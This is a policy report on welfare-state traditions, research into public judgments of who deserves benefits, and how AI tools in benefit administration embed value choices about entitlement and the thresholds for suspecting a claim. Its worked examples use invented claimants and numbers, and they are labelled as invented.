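# Whose values a state-deployed AI should serve when welfare traditions conflict

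## The three welfare traditions and the steps of a benefit decision

Governments of rich countries pay cash benefits to people who are old, ill, out of work, bringing up children or poor, and public agencies decide who receives them. Suppose an agency buys one AI system to help decide claims. The system's designers need to know what makes a decision good, which the law only partly defines. Does a woman's claim depend on what her husband earns? Should the agency pay her while it waits for a missing payslip? If she missed an appointment and the rules excuse absences for a "good reason", who decides whether her reason qualifies?

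The husband's wages concern entitlement, a claim to a benefit that the state owes once stated conditions are met. The payslip concerns suspicion, meaning how much doubt about a claim may delay, reduce or stop a payment. The missed appointment concerns discretion, the room that rules leave a caseworker (the official who handles an individual's claim) to choose between lawful decisions. Welfare states have settled these questions differently, and software written around one country's answers will apply them in another country unless somebody changes it.

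### What Esping-Andersen measured

Most comparisons of welfare states start from *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), by the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen. He compared 18 rich democracies using data from 1980, and judged them by what their programmes did for people rather than by how much they spent, because "it is difficult to imagine that anyone struggled for spending per se." His main yardstick was decommodification, the degree to which individuals or families can keep up a socially acceptable standard of living without taking part in the market. In his terms, workers who must sell their labour to eat are commodities, and a benefit makes them less dependent on selling it if the benefit is high enough and easy enough to get.

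He scored old-age pensions, sickness benefit and unemployment benefit. For pensions, he looked at the minimum and the standard pension as shares of a normal worker's take-home pay, the years of contributions required, and the share of the cost that individuals bore. He gave each country 1, 2 or 3 points on each item. He doubled the points for benefit levels because he reasoned that expected income decides whether people can afford not to work, then multiplied the total by the proportion of old people who drew a pension. He scored sickness and unemployment benefit in much the same way, with waiting days and the length of payment among the items. The maximum score is 18 for pensions and 15 for each of the others, 48 in all.

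He also measured stratification, the way benefits sort people into ranks. Separate pension funds for every occupation preserve differences of status, while reliance on poor relief divides those who live on the state from those who live on the market. To see how state, market and family share the work of providing welfare, he looked mostly at the balance of public and private pensions.

| 1980 | United States | Germany | Sweden |
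|---|---|---|---|
| Decommodification, total | 13.8 | 27.7 | 39.1 |
| Pensions | 7.0 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Sickness benefit | 0.0 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| Unemployment benefit | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Major occupational pension schemes | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Means-tested poor relief, % of public social spending | 18.2 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Private pensions, % of all pensions | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Basic benefit as a share of the maximum | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

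The average across the 18 countries was 27.2. An average Swede who fell ill or grew old could stop work on close to normal pay with few conditions, while the United States had no sickness programme to score. But Sweden scored slightly below the United States on unemployment benefits, and below Britain too. Anyone who modelled an unemployment system on Sweden's because of the country's overall reputation would have misjudged that benefit.

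### One old-age benefit from each tradition

Esping-Andersen sorted the countries into three clusters, which he called regimes. The regimes differ, for example, in how they treat a 67-year-old woman with little money and a patchy record of paid work.

In the liberal tradition (typically the United States, Britain and Australia), the market is the normal source of income and the state helps people who prove they are poor. The American benefit for her is Supplemental Security Income, which goes to old, blind and disabled people who pass a means test. This test checks income and savings, often those of the whole household. Payments are modest, the rules are strict, and claiming carries a stigma. Esping-Andersen traced such benefits to the old poor laws, which aimed to make relief unattractive to anyone who could work.

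Germany's public pension belongs to the conservative-corporatist tradition, as does much of the welfare provision in Austria and France. Here she draws a pension based on what she or her husband paid in. The scheme descends from Bismarck's social insurance, and the 1957 reform tied pensions to earnings with the stated aim of restoring status differences that the older system had eroded. It scored only 8.5, despite its high standing among Germans, because it demanded long contribution records and heavy individual contributions for a fairly modest return. Social insurance in these countries typically excluded wives without jobs, and the state stepped in only when the family could no longer help.

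Sweden in 1980 would have paid her a flat basic pension as a citizen or long-time resident, whatever she had earned. This is the social-democratic tradition, which Denmark and Norway share. Sweden added a compulsory earnings-related pension so that the middle classes would stay in the public system and keep paying for it. Work still mattered in the Nordic countries. Esping-Andersen argues that the arrangement is so expensive that it depends on nearly everybody having a job.

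Each benefit reflects an idea of fairness (help the poorest, return what people paid in, or treat residents alike), but the country's citizens may not share that idea.

### What the critics changed

Some of the trouble came from errors in addition. In *Decommodification and the Worlds of Welfare Revisited*, the British social-policy researcher Clare Bambra added up the published scores again and found that Japan's three came to 22.3, not the 27.1 Esping-Andersen had printed, and that the American total should have been 14.2. Correcting both totals slightly changes the average and the spread, which lowers the line between the low and middle groups from 23.4 to 23.0. Japan then falls into the liberal group, while Britain, at 23.4, and Ireland, at 23.3, move out of it into the middle group.

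Britain's classification as a conservative welfare state depends on four tenths of a point, so the country does not fit securely into either type. Bambra's more serious complaint is about the dividing line itself. Esping-Andersen placed countries above, below or inside a band around the average, so his method can produce no more than three groups. When Bambra applied it to data from 1998 and 1999, Canada rose to the middle group and Denmark fell into it, while Norway and Sweden stayed near the top and the United States, Australia and New Zealand stayed at the bottom. Lyle Scruggs and James Allan replicated the study separately in 2006, and some countries changed groups in their version too. *Going beyond The three worlds of welfare capitalism* (Bambra, 2007) notes that their results differed substantially from the original.

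Feminist scholars objected to decommodification as a measure because it tracks how easily a worker can leave the labour market, which presupposes a worker who is in it. Deeming (2014), in *Social democracy and social policy in neoliberal times*, calls the notion "inherently male". A woman at home may be more concerned with whether she can get a wage at all, or an income that does not pass through her husband. Critics proposed measuring this directly and called it defamilisation. Esping-Andersen partly accepted the objection. In the preface to a later book, *Social Foundations of postindustrial economies*, he credits feminist critics with showing him how much a fresh look at the family could explain. The objection matters for claims software because a household means test can end a wife's entitlement when her husband gets a pay rise.

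Others proposed more types. Stephan Leibfried, Maurizio Ferrera and Giuliano Bonoli each argued that adding Spain, Portugal and Greece to the comparison calls for a southern European type, which would also include Italy. Bambra describes this type as a patchwork of meagre and generous schemes, combined with heavy reliance on relatives and charities. Francis Castles and Deborah Mitchell proposed a "radical" type for Australia, New Zealand and Britain, which in their analysis pursued equality through targeted benefits instead of high spending.

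A country can means-test benefits because it distrusts the poor or because it wants to give them the most, so its programmes alone may not reveal its values. Australia is an example. It came last in Esping-Andersen's index partly because he gave means-tested schemes half weight, holding that they barely amount to a right. Bambra calls that weighting arbitrary. Esping-Andersen himself reports that Australian and New Zealand labour movements favoured income-tested benefits because these seemed to redistribute more.

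No country runs only one kind of programme, either. Esping-Andersen conceded that there is "no single pure case". For example, America's main retirement scheme, Social Security, is compulsory social insurance with a good deal of redistribution. Deeming points out that Switzerland came out conservative on Esping-Andersen's index of decommodification but liberal on his index of stratification. Bambra (2005), in *Cash Versus Services*, adds that researchers built these typologies on cash benefits and then generalised to health care and everything else. That criticism is fair, but it is minor for a system that decides cash claims.

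Most researchers still classify a core group of countries the same way. In *Thirty years of the 'Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism'*, Powell, Yörük and Bargu describe a review of 23 studies by Emanuele Ferragina and Martin Seeleib-Kaiser, which found that seven countries were placed in the same type more than 80 per cent of the time: Sweden, Norway and Denmark; France, Germany and Austria; and the United States. Switzerland and the Netherlands were hybrids. Powell and colleagues found less agreement in their own newer review, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Buhr and Stoy supported the typology. Bertin, Carrino and Pantalone (2021) attribute this conflict partly to loose definitions of terms such as "regime". *Worlds of welfare in time*, which examined data at five-year intervals from 1950 to 2000, did not find three lasting clusters with the original measures. It did find three after adding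 social services, gender, poverty and efforts to move people into work to the analysis.

The typology is unreliable for classifying countries but much more useful for describing the principles behind their programmes. This report therefore treats the three traditions as ideal types, deliberately simplified models that no country fits exactly, and applies the labels to individual benefits before applying them to states. Britain pays a contributory state pension, a means-tested working-age benefit and a child benefit that needs no contribution record. An AI system that served the whole of British social security would routinely encounter all three traditions.

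### From application to appeal

Agencies can use three different kinds of software in a benefit decision. A rules engine applies eligibility rules that people have written in advance. The same facts always give the same answer, and a reviewer can trace which rule produced it. A risk-scoring model uses past cases to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, or how likely a claimant is to have some outcome, such as a year without work. An error score of 0.08 means that about 8 in 100 similar past claims proved wrong, but it does not identify which claims are wrong. A language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text, can read a file, answer a question or draft a letter. Agencies can also combine these tools, for example by having a language model collect the facts, call the rules engine and pass on the result.

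A cleaner whose employer has halved her hours might claim a means-tested supplement. The first step is her application, where a language model may explain the form or turn her account into answers. Mistakes at this step are hard to detect later. If the model's output wrongly suggests that she does not qualify and she gives up, the agency has no refusal on record to review.

In the next step, she sends her evidence: a bank statement, a tenancy agreement and one of the two payslips the office asks for. A language model can pull the figures from the documents, and ordinary data matching can compare them with tax records.

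The rules engine can check age, residence and savings on its own. But the claimant has a lodger, and the benefit treats couples as one household. Before the engine can determine her eligibility, a caseworker, or a language model reading the file, has to enter yes or no for "lives with a partner".

The amount follows by arithmetic. Suppose the scheme pays 900 euros a month, ignores the first 200 of household earnings and deducts 60 cents for each euro above that. She earns 700, so she receives 900 − 0.6 × 500 = 600 euros. If the lodger counts as her partner and earns 1,500, the household earns 2,200 and the formula gives 900 − 0.6 × 2,000, which is below zero, so she gets nothing. The engine calculates correctly in both cases, but the result depends on the earlier decision about whether the lodger is her partner.

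Claimants usually have to meet conditions to be paid, such as looking for more hours of work or attending interviews. The agency may use a risk score to identify claimants who seem likely to stay out of work and give them extra help or supervision. If a claimant misses an interview, a language model might read her explanation and recommend whether to accept it or impose a sanction, which is a cut in benefit for breaking a condition.

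Agencies can check a claim before the first payment or years after it. Risk scores are used mainly at this step, and several welfare states have used them to rank claims so that investigators look at the highest-scoring ones first. Somebody at the agency still has to decide how high a score must be to justify an investigation.

At appeal, the claimant asks a reviewer or a tribunal to reconsider the decision. The rules engine's trace helps her because it shows which rule was applied to which fact, and she can dispute either. A language model can summarise the file for the reviewer, but it may leave out the line that would have won her case. The risk score helps her least because it is based on her claim's resemblance to others that were wrong, which is not a fact about her that she could disprove.

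A residence-based child benefit would skip most of these steps, since the office needs to confirm little more than a birth and an address. A contributory pension depends largely on a record the state already holds. Means-tested benefits depend on the most facts, and those facts change from month to month, so all three kinds of software have the most to do there and the most chances to go wrong.

### Value specification

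In the missing payslip example, the law requires only "sufficient evidence" of earnings. The agency could pay the claimant on the one payslip it has and recover the money later if she earned more than she said. It could also hold the payment until the other payslip arrives, or refuse the claim after fourteen days and let her apply again. Paying at once risks a wrongful payment (money paid on an invalid claim), while refusing risks a wrongful denial (the rejection of a valid one). Data can't settle which is worse, because that depends on how much a month without rent money matters compared with a month of overpaid benefit.

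Value specification means choosing what an AI system should treat as better or worse and expressing that choice in writing or through training. In a rules engine, the choice might be expressed as a line of code that releases or blocks a payment when a file is incomplete. In a risk score, it might be the number of honest claimants the agency will delay to catch one invalid claim. In a language model, it could be a sentence in the instructions ("if one document is missing, recommend provisional payment") or thousands of training examples in which graders preferred the more lenient answer.

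An agency can also leave the matter undecided, but the system will still act in some way. The rules engine may hold every incomplete file in a queue, so the cleaner goes unpaid even though nobody decided that she should. A language model falls back on its default values, the priorities it shows when nobody has told it which to follow.

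## Entitlement: need, contribution and residence as grounds for a claim

A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it. An agency that refuses her breaks the law, and she can take her case to a tribunal, whereas a charity that turns her away owes her no explanation. Need creates an entitlement only where a rule makes need a condition, so a destitute migrant who has just arrived may have no claim, while a millionaire may be entitled to a state pension.

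Deservingness is a judgment that a person merits help, regardless of legal entitlement. Heuer and Zimmermann (2020) describe it as a continuum from "very deserving" to "very undeserving", on which people place social groups according to what they think of the groups' attitudes and actions. By contrast, a claimant either meets the conditions for an entitlement or doesn't, although the amount may vary.

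Entitlement and desert are hard to keep apart in practice. The English Poor Laws of the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries were meant to separate the "deserving" from the "undeserving" poor, as *COVID-19 and (mis)understanding public attitudes to social security* recounts. Modern benefit law mostly bases claims on facts instead, but legislators choose which facts count, often on grounds of desert. For example, a rule that delays payment to people who resign gives someone who chose to leave her job a weaker claim than someone who was dismissed.

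### One claimant under three rules

Maria, an invented claimant, is 34. She has eight months of recent contributions and has just left her job to care for her sick father. She lives with a partner who takes home an average wage of 2,600 euros a month, and they have modest savings of 6,000 euros.

The liberal tradition favours need as the ground for a claim, the conservative-corporatist tradition favours contribution, and the social-democratic tradition favours residence. The rules below are simplified, and their thresholds are invented.

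| Ground | Pay if | Maria's result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Household income is under €1,800 a month and savings are under €10,000 | Refused: income is €2,600 | Her partner loses his job or moves out |
| Contribution | The claimant paid in for 12 of the last 30 months and had good cause to leave her job | Refused: she has 8 months | Four more months of contributions, if the agency accepts her reason for leaving |
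| Residence | The claimant lives lawfully in the country and is caring for a sick relative | Paid | She moves abroad |

Maria is refused under the two rules for unrelated reasons. Twenty years of contributions would not help her under the need rule, because her work record does not count. Her partner's wage is irrelevant under the contribution rule, so she would still not qualify if he had no income.

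The rules for means-tested and contributory benefits depend on different facts, so an agency that reused its means-testing software for a contributory benefit would collect a claimant's partner's bank statements for no legal purpose.

### Maria's claim in Britain, Germany and Sweden

Britain's Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, comes close to the need rule. Couples claim jointly, both incomes count, and a household with more than £16,000 in savings gets nothing. If her partner earned an average wage, Maria would probably get no payment, though high rent or children could change that. Although Britain is the typical liberal country, England and Wales also have a benefit whose grounds look social-democratic. Carer's Allowance ignores a partner's wage and the couple's savings and requires no contributions. Maria could receive it if she spent at least 35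 hours a week caring for her father and he received a qualifying disability benefit.

German unemployment insurance normally requires twelve months of insured work in the previous thirty, so she would not qualify, just as she did not under the contribution rule. Four more months of insured work might not be enough, because she would also have to be available for work, which is difficult for a full-time carer. The employment agency can also withhold payment for up to twelve weeks from people who resign without an important reason.

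In Sweden, Maria would probably get neither unemployment benefit nor social assistance, although the ideal type's simple residence rule paid her. Larsen (2008), in *The institutional logic of welfare attitudes*, describes Swedish cover for unemployed people as a long period of unemployment benefit, surrounded by services and benefits for all residents, such as health care and child allowance. Means-tested social assistance covers people who have not qualified for unemployment benefit. To qualify, Maria would need a sufficient work record and would have to be looking for a job. Social assistance would count her partner's wage.

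Sweden would still help her as a resident, but much of that help would be a service, such as home care for her father, which might have allowed her to keep her job. According to Larsen, American support for unemployed people also begins with unemployment benefit and ends with help for those without savings. The two countries differ mainly in how long the first stage lasts and in what every resident gets.

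### The CARIN criteria and their revision

The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed in 2000 that people judge deservingness on five grounds, now called the CARIN criteria:

- Control: people favour claimants who could not have prevented their hardship. Maria resigned, but she did not choose her father's illness.
- Attitude: they favour those who seem grateful and compliant.
- Reciprocity: they favour those who have contributed to society or are trying to. Maria paid in for eight months, and some people would count her unpaid care.
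- Identity: they favour people like themselves.
- Need: they favour those who are worse off, so her partner's wage counts against her.

*Settlement deservingness perceptions of climate change, economic, and political migrant groups* points out that CARIN is a descriptive theory. It describes how people judge who deserves help but doesn't endorse their judgments, so an agency can't justify favouring grateful claimants by showing that voters favour them.

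The criteria help explain a ranking that Richard Coughlin found in every country he compared in 1980. According to Larsen, the public was most willing to support old people, followed by sick and disabled people, needy families, unemployed people and, last, those on social assistance. Control seems to matter most in that ranking, since the public believes unemployed people have more control over their situation than pensioners do.

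The definitions of attitude and reciprocity overlapped, however. Researchers could count an active job search as a sign of either, and some used one question to measure both. *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions* (Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues, 2021) limited attitude to expressions of gratitude and limited reciprocity to past contributions. It added a separate criterion, effort, for what a person is doing now to contribute later.

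The researchers tested this version on 400 Germans and 360 Americans in late 2019, after a trial run with 334 other Americans. Each respondent read eight descriptions of unemployed men, all aged 35 with previously average incomes, and said what percentage of his old salary each man should receive. The researchers varied the other details at random to measure each one's effect.

Respondents cut the benefit by about ten percentage points for a man who had resigned, and by about as much for one who was not looking for work. Compared with one year of contributions, eight years raised the benefit in both Germany and the United States, while four years raised it only in the United States. Having dependants made a clear difference only if the man supported a partner and three children. Germans gave less to men born in Italy, Romania or Morocco, but not to those born in Austria. Americans gave less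 to men born in Canada and every other foreign country on the list except Mexico.

Gratitude hardly mattered to respondents. Some of the men saw their benefit as generous aid, others as an entitlement they had earned by paying taxes. This difference had no statistically significant effect in Germany and only a barely significant one in the United States, so respondents in both countries were willing to let a claimant regard his benefit as a right. Knotz and colleagues dropped attitude from the list and renamed it NICER, for need, identity, control, effort and reciprocity.

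The experiment covered only unemployment benefit and no Nordic country. It included only two reasons for being out of work, redundancy and voluntary resignation, so the ten-point penalty can't be applied to Maria. A claims system could make the same simplification. If its form has one box for "left voluntarily", Maria's file looks the same as that of someone who quit out of boredom, and since she isn't applying for jobs, it also shows no effort to find work. The caseworker or language model reading the file then has to decide whether caring for a parent excuses both the resignation and the lack of job applications.

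People can interpret even a seemingly neutral detail differently. In an example from Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot, a claimant has some extra income. One person concludes that he needs less help, another suspects fraud, and a third is glad that he works. *Mapping the meanings of welfare deservingness* makes a similar point about opinions as a whole, which may concern economic redistribution for one person and cultural values for another. People also use information that researchers don't expect them to use. In a survey of 3,916 Americans, Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) found that respondents were less willing to help claimants who had been to university.

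### Focus groups in three countries

Survey experiments give people the criteria and measure how strongly they respond to them. *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research* (Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot, 2018) analysed group discussions from Britain, Germany and Denmark to learn which grounds people raise unprompted. Research teams held the discussions in autumn 2016, with four groups in each country: middle-class people, working-class people, pensioners and young adults. Ninety people took part, 37 in Britain, 31 in Germany and 22 in Denmark, where many cancelled or failed to appear.

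Each two-hour session covered six people: an unemployed person, a 70-year-old, a family on an average income, a low earner, a well-paid worker and an immigrant. The descriptions were kept brief so that participants would have to ask for whatever they thought relevant. Participants discussed what each person should get from the state and then ranked all six. Three researchers coded only the statements that gave a reason for granting or withholding support, and at least two had to agree on each code.

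British participants asked about rent, heating bills, and the number of earners and dependants, and all four groups used need to rank the six people. They disagreed about who was needy. Some worried about pensioners, but one young participant called them "as sound as a pound". Means tests were popular for everything from childcare to pensions, but most people wanted health care to be free for all. Some blamed people's bad health on their own behaviour, such as drug use or unhealthy eating, which nobody did in the German or Danish groups.

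The German participants asked how long a person had worked and how much he had paid in. One working-class participant thought that a long-term unemployed man should get back what he had contributed, "regardless of need". Another objected that a 22-year-old has hardly paid in anything, and asked whether he should "go hungry or beg on the street" if he lost his job. Contribution was the main principle, but it was limited by need. Some of the pensioners rejected the contribution principle for their own pensions and proposed that everybody get the same 1,500 euros a month.

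No single criterion led in Denmark. Participants kept returning to whether someone as rich as A.P. Møller, the late founder of the country's largest multinational company, should get a state pension. Some thought it pointless because he didn't need the money. Others replied that he had paid high taxes, or that he was a resident like anyone else. Many at first refused to rank the six people, and one called the exercise "very un-welfare-state-like". When pressed, most settled on need. Danish participants seldom blamed unemployed people for their situation, and they were the only ones to defend spending on education and children as an investment that benefits society.

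Participants in all three countries disagreed about immigrants, largely according to the period they had in mind. Those who looked at past contributions tended to exclude newcomers, while those who thought of the taxes newcomers would pay later tended to include them. Participants rarely mentioned attitude, which fits the result of Knotz and colleagues. They also rarely mentioned identity, but they may have been reluctant to admit in front of strangers that they prefer people like themselves.

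The national pattern matches the three traditions closely, perhaps too closely for such small groups, which Laenen and colleagues do not present as representative. The moderators' instructions also differed. A British moderator asked for a ranking by "level of entitlement", while a Danish one asked people to place the six on a scale from those who most needed the welfare state's help to those who least deserved it. That wording may partly explain why the Danes eventually chose need. In 2018 the researchers wrote that participants echoed their country's institutions "to some extent", which suits the evidence better than "to a large extent", the wording in the journal version, *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research* (2019).

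Need was the leading criterion in the British discussions but a weak one in the survey experiment. The tasks may explain this, since the discussions covered all kinds of support for six very different people, while participants in the experiment judged what share of his salary an unemployed man should keep. People who think social assistance should go to those in need may still think the level of an insurance payment should depend on contributions.

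### Shared rankings, different levels of severity

In 2016 and 2017 the European Social Survey put a similar question to far more people, asking 44,387 respondents in 23 countries when an unemployed person should lose benefits. Fink, Grand and Tiemann analysed the answers in *The Deserving and the Undeserving*. Each respondent heard about one of four people, chosen at random: an unemployed person with no further details, one aged 20 to 25, one in their fifties, or a single parent with a three-year-old. All four had worked before and were looking for a job.

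The respondent then chose how much of the benefit the person should lose in each of three situations: turning down a job that paid much less than the old one, turning down a job that required much less education, and refusing to do regular unpaid work in the local area. The options were none of it, a small part, half or all.

Respondents let the claimant keep everything in 27.4 per cent of answers and took everything away in 21.2 per cent. (Fink and colleagues swap these two labels in their text, but their charts support only this reading.) Respondents treated single parents most leniently, then people in their fifties, then claimants described without details, and treated young people most harshly. This order held in every country except Spain and Portugal, where respondents were harder on older claimants than on young ones. Fink and colleagues attribute this to extreme youth unemployment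 in both countries, which made it hard to blame young people for having no job.

The effects were small. When the job paid too little, respondents cut a single parent's benefit by about 8 percentage points less than they cut the benefit of the person described without details. Age changed the cut by only about 2 points. Starker descriptions might have produced larger differences, since all four claimants had a work history and none seemed lazy.

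Countries differed much more in how severe their respondents were. Respondents took away the whole benefit in 37 per cent of answers in Norway, 29 in Sweden, 26 in Britain, 17 in Finland and 9 in Germany. Perhaps surprisingly, Norway and Sweden were harsher than Britain. Fink and colleagues could not easily explain the differences by type of economy or by the main economic indicators. Norwegians and Swedes may accept generous benefits on the understanding that everybody who can work does, which would fit Esping-Andersen's point that the Nordic model depends on nearly full employment, but the survey can't confirm this. Grand and Tiemann (2020), in an earlier analysis under the same title, caution that the answers also reflect whether people think sanctions work, so they do not measure deservingness alone.

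A smaller experiment found even more agreement. Aarøe and Petersen (2014), in *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, surveyed roughly 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes on whether social welfare rules should become stricter for people like a particular man. When they were told nothing about him, Americans favoured stricter rules more than Danes did. Both groups were willing to help if they read that he had always worked, had lost his job through an injury and wanted a new one, and unwilling if they read that he was lazy. With either description, the difference between the countries was no longer statistically significant. Without a description, Americans had apparently been more inclined to imagine a lazy man.

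Aarøe and Petersen trace this agreement to an evolved instinct for detecting cheats, but their experiment doesn't establish its origin. It also used two extreme cases that leave little room for disagreement. Maria's case is harder because she gave up a job for a good reason. Still, the two experiments suggest that people in different countries rank claimants in much the same way and disagree more about how strict to be and what to assume when a file contains little information.

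### Whether institutions shape opinion or follow it

Larsen argues that benefit systems produce these national assumptions in three ways. The first concerns who receives benefits. A means-tested scheme has to separate the needy from everyone else, which encourages the public to ask where the line should be and whether the people below it are to blame. A universal scheme has no such line, and few people can work out whether they gain or lose from it over a lifetime.

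The second is the distance between unemployed people and the majority. Where benefits are generous, people without jobs can live in ordinary neighbourhoods and use the same schools and childcare as others, so they remain recognisably part of the same society. According to figures Larsen cites, 8 per cent of unemployed Danes had less than half the mean income, against 27 per cent of unemployed Germans and 49 per cent of unemployed people in Great Britain. The third is the supply of jobs. If low-paid service work seems plentiful, people conclude that anyone who wants a job can find one.

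He tested the argument with a 1990 survey that asked 25,679 people in 16 countries why some people live in need. Among Americans, 39 per cent answered "laziness and lack of will power", compared with 23 per cent of West Germans and 16 per cent of Swedes. Across all 16 countries, the share was 13.4 percentage points lower in social-democratic countries than in liberal ones. It was 5 points lower in conservative countries than in liberal ones, but with so few countries that difference could easily be chance. People blamed laziness less often where unemployment was higher, which may explain why 37 per cent did so in Austria, where unemployment was low. Controlling for ethnic diversity, the main rival explanation, reduced the social-democratic effect only slightly.

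This evidence is suggestive but limited. Sixteen countries is a small sample for a statistical model, and Larsen had to use one question about laziness as a proxy for several criteria because no better comparative data existed. Ten years later, Tijs Laenen (2018) judged that strong evidence for the influence of institutions on welfare attitudes "has been lacking to date", and therefore compared benefit schemes instead of countries. The sanctions survey partly supports Larsen's argument. Mass youth unemployment in Spain and Portugal seemed to shift blame away from the young, as his third mechanism predicts, but Spanish respondents were among the most severe overall.

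Public opinion can also shape institutions. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they have reason to build a welfare state that voters consider fair. Knotz and colleagues cite research showing that governments are less likely to cut benefits for groups with a good public image and more likely to expand them. When governments tighten the conditions for unemployment benefit, they typically start with the young and exempt older workers. Respondents in nearly every country of the European Social Survey chose the same order of severity.

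Laenen and colleagues think it most likely that policy and opinion continually shape each other. A comparison of countries at one moment can't separate the two influences, because either could explain why Germans value contributions and Germany has contributory benefits. If both are at work, people's answers to a poll about benefits partly reflect the benefits they already know. An agency that trained its system on British answers, for instance, would be using the views of people who have lived with means tests for most of their lives.

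## Suspicion: how much doubt should stop a payment

The cleaner in the earlier example sent one payslip when the office asked for two. Officials can agree on the rule for her claim and still disagree about paying her this week, because they don't know whether she meets it. Suspicion can be expressed as a threshold that the probability of a claim being valid must exceed before the agency will pay, with a suspicious agency setting the threshold high.

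Suspicion differs from fraud control. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and many wrongful payments come from honest mistakes by claimants or officials. An agency can pursue fraud vigorously and still be slow to stop payments, for instance by paying claimants during investigations.

Conditions on benefits are also separate from suspicion. A duty to look for work is part of entitlement because it determines what must be true of the claimant, whereas suspicion is about how sure the office must be that she has looked. Paperwork can also keep people from a benefit when nobody doubts them. If a form takes three hours to fill in, a claimant may give up before anyone has judged her claim. Researchers call these difficulties of claiming "administrative burden".

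### A rule for paying under doubt

Suppose an official can only pay or refuse, and believes that a claim has probability p of being valid. Paying does harm if the claim is invalid, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × L_pay, where L_pay is the harm of a wrongful payment. Refusing does harm if the claim is valid, so its expected harm is p × L_deny, where L_deny is the harm of a wrongful denial. Paying is the better choice when

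p × L_deny > (1 − p) × L_pay,

which rearranges to

p > L_pay / (L_pay + L_deny).

The rule comes from decision theory. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general version for machine learning, and Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) derives it step by step. Its example is cancer screening, where missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm.

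To apply the rule to the cleaner, suppose a wrongful payment of 600 euros does 300 euros' worth of harm, because the agency usually recovers half. A wrongful denial costs her the 600 euros and another 300 in late fees. The threshold is then 300 / (300 + 900) = 0.25, so the office should pay her if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that her claim is valid, even if it thinks the claim is probably invalid. In Elkan's opposite example, a bank can reasonably block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

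Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so neither needs an exact figure, but someone still has to decide whose losses count. An agency that counted only its own budget would record refusing a valid claim as a saving of 600 euros. Elkan's framework excludes such figures by requiring that an error always count as a greater loss than the correct decision. Without that requirement, the best policy under the formula can be to treat every case alike, which here means refusing everyone.

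Courts have long used such thresholds. *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) puts the usual civil standard of proof at a probability of 0.51, "clear and convincing evidence" at roughly 0.75 and proof beyond reasonable doubt at roughly 0.95. The last figure implies that convicting an innocent person is about nineteen times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

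They also argue that the required confidence should depend on how the decision affects the person. An employer needs stronger evidence of misconduct to dismiss someone than to turn down an applicant, because people build their lives around what they already have. The same reasoning suggests that an agency should need more evidence to stop a benefit that has paid the rent for two years than to refuse a new claim. It should need still more evidence to call the claimant a fraudster, since that label can follow her elsewhere.

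In some cases Schauer and Zeckhauser would let an employer reject a job applicant on a 6 per cent chance of serious misconduct. They assume there are several candidates, the employer gives no reasons and the rejected person can look for work elsewhere. A refused benefit claimant usually has no other state to turn to, so the argument for acting on slight doubts doesn't apply to her.

### Ten thousand invented claims

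In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 300, or 3 per cent, are invalid. A risk score flags 80 per cent of the invalid claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the valid ones. That makes 240 invalid claims and 970 valid ones, 1,210 in all. About 80 per cent of the flagged claims are valid because valid claims far outnumber invalid ones.

A flagged claim has a 0.80 chance of being valid, so the agency can pay it under a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5 but not 0.9. Suppose that 210 of the flagged claims also conflict with tax records, and that 84 of these, or 40 per cent, are valid. The agency can pay these 210 claims under a threshold of 0.1 but not 0.5. Of the other 1,000 flagged claims, 88.6 per cent are valid. More than 99 per cent of the 8,790 claims without a flag are valid, so the agency can pay them under all three thresholds.

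| Threshold | Harm of a wrongful denial compared with a wrongful payment | Claims refused | Wrongful denials | Wrongful payments | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nine times as great | 0 | 0 | 300 | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | Equal | 210 | 84 | 174 | 97.4% |
| 0.9 | One ninth as great | 1,210 | 970 | 60 | 89.7% |

The evidence is the same in every row. The middle row is the most accurate, but choosing it for that reason assumes that the two errors are equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which are designed for accuracy, build in this assumption by using a threshold of 0.5. An agency that asks a supplier for the most accurate system is therefore treating a lost month's rent and a month's overpayment as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

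Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. A system that wrongly refused 300 valid claims and caught every invalid one would be 97 per cent accurate, the same as one that paid everybody. Ling and Sheng add that when one kind of case is rare, treating every case as the common kind often gives the highest accuracy. In a benefit office with few invalid claims, a score can therefore be highly accurate even if it is useless for finding them.

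### Asking for more proof

Officials usually have a third option, to ask the claimant for more evidence. Suppose the agency writes to all 1,210 flagged claimants. Forty of the 240 invalid claims are still paid, and a tenth of the 970 valid claimants never reply and lose their benefit. The agency then makes 97 wrongful denials and 100 wrongful payments, fewer errors than in any row of the table, but 873 valid claimants must answer a letter and may wait for their money.

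The result depends heavily on how many valid claimants fail to reply. If three in ten did, there would be 391 errors, more than if the agency had paid everyone without asking. Even if only a tenth failed to reply, an agency that considers a wrongful denial nine times as bad as a wrongful payment should prefer to pay everyone. The 97 denials would count as 873 wrongful payments, far more than the 200 that the letters prevent.

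The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser suggested in 1982 that a tiresome application process could improve the targeting of benefits, because people with good earning prospects would find it a waste of time. It could also worsen targeting, since people who are ill, poor or badly educated may find forms harder than others do.

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) tested this on American disability benefits, using the closure of 118 Social Security offices. The offices helped people apply but did not judge whether they were disabled. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs some years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people awarded benefits by 16 per cent. The closures therefore disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified.

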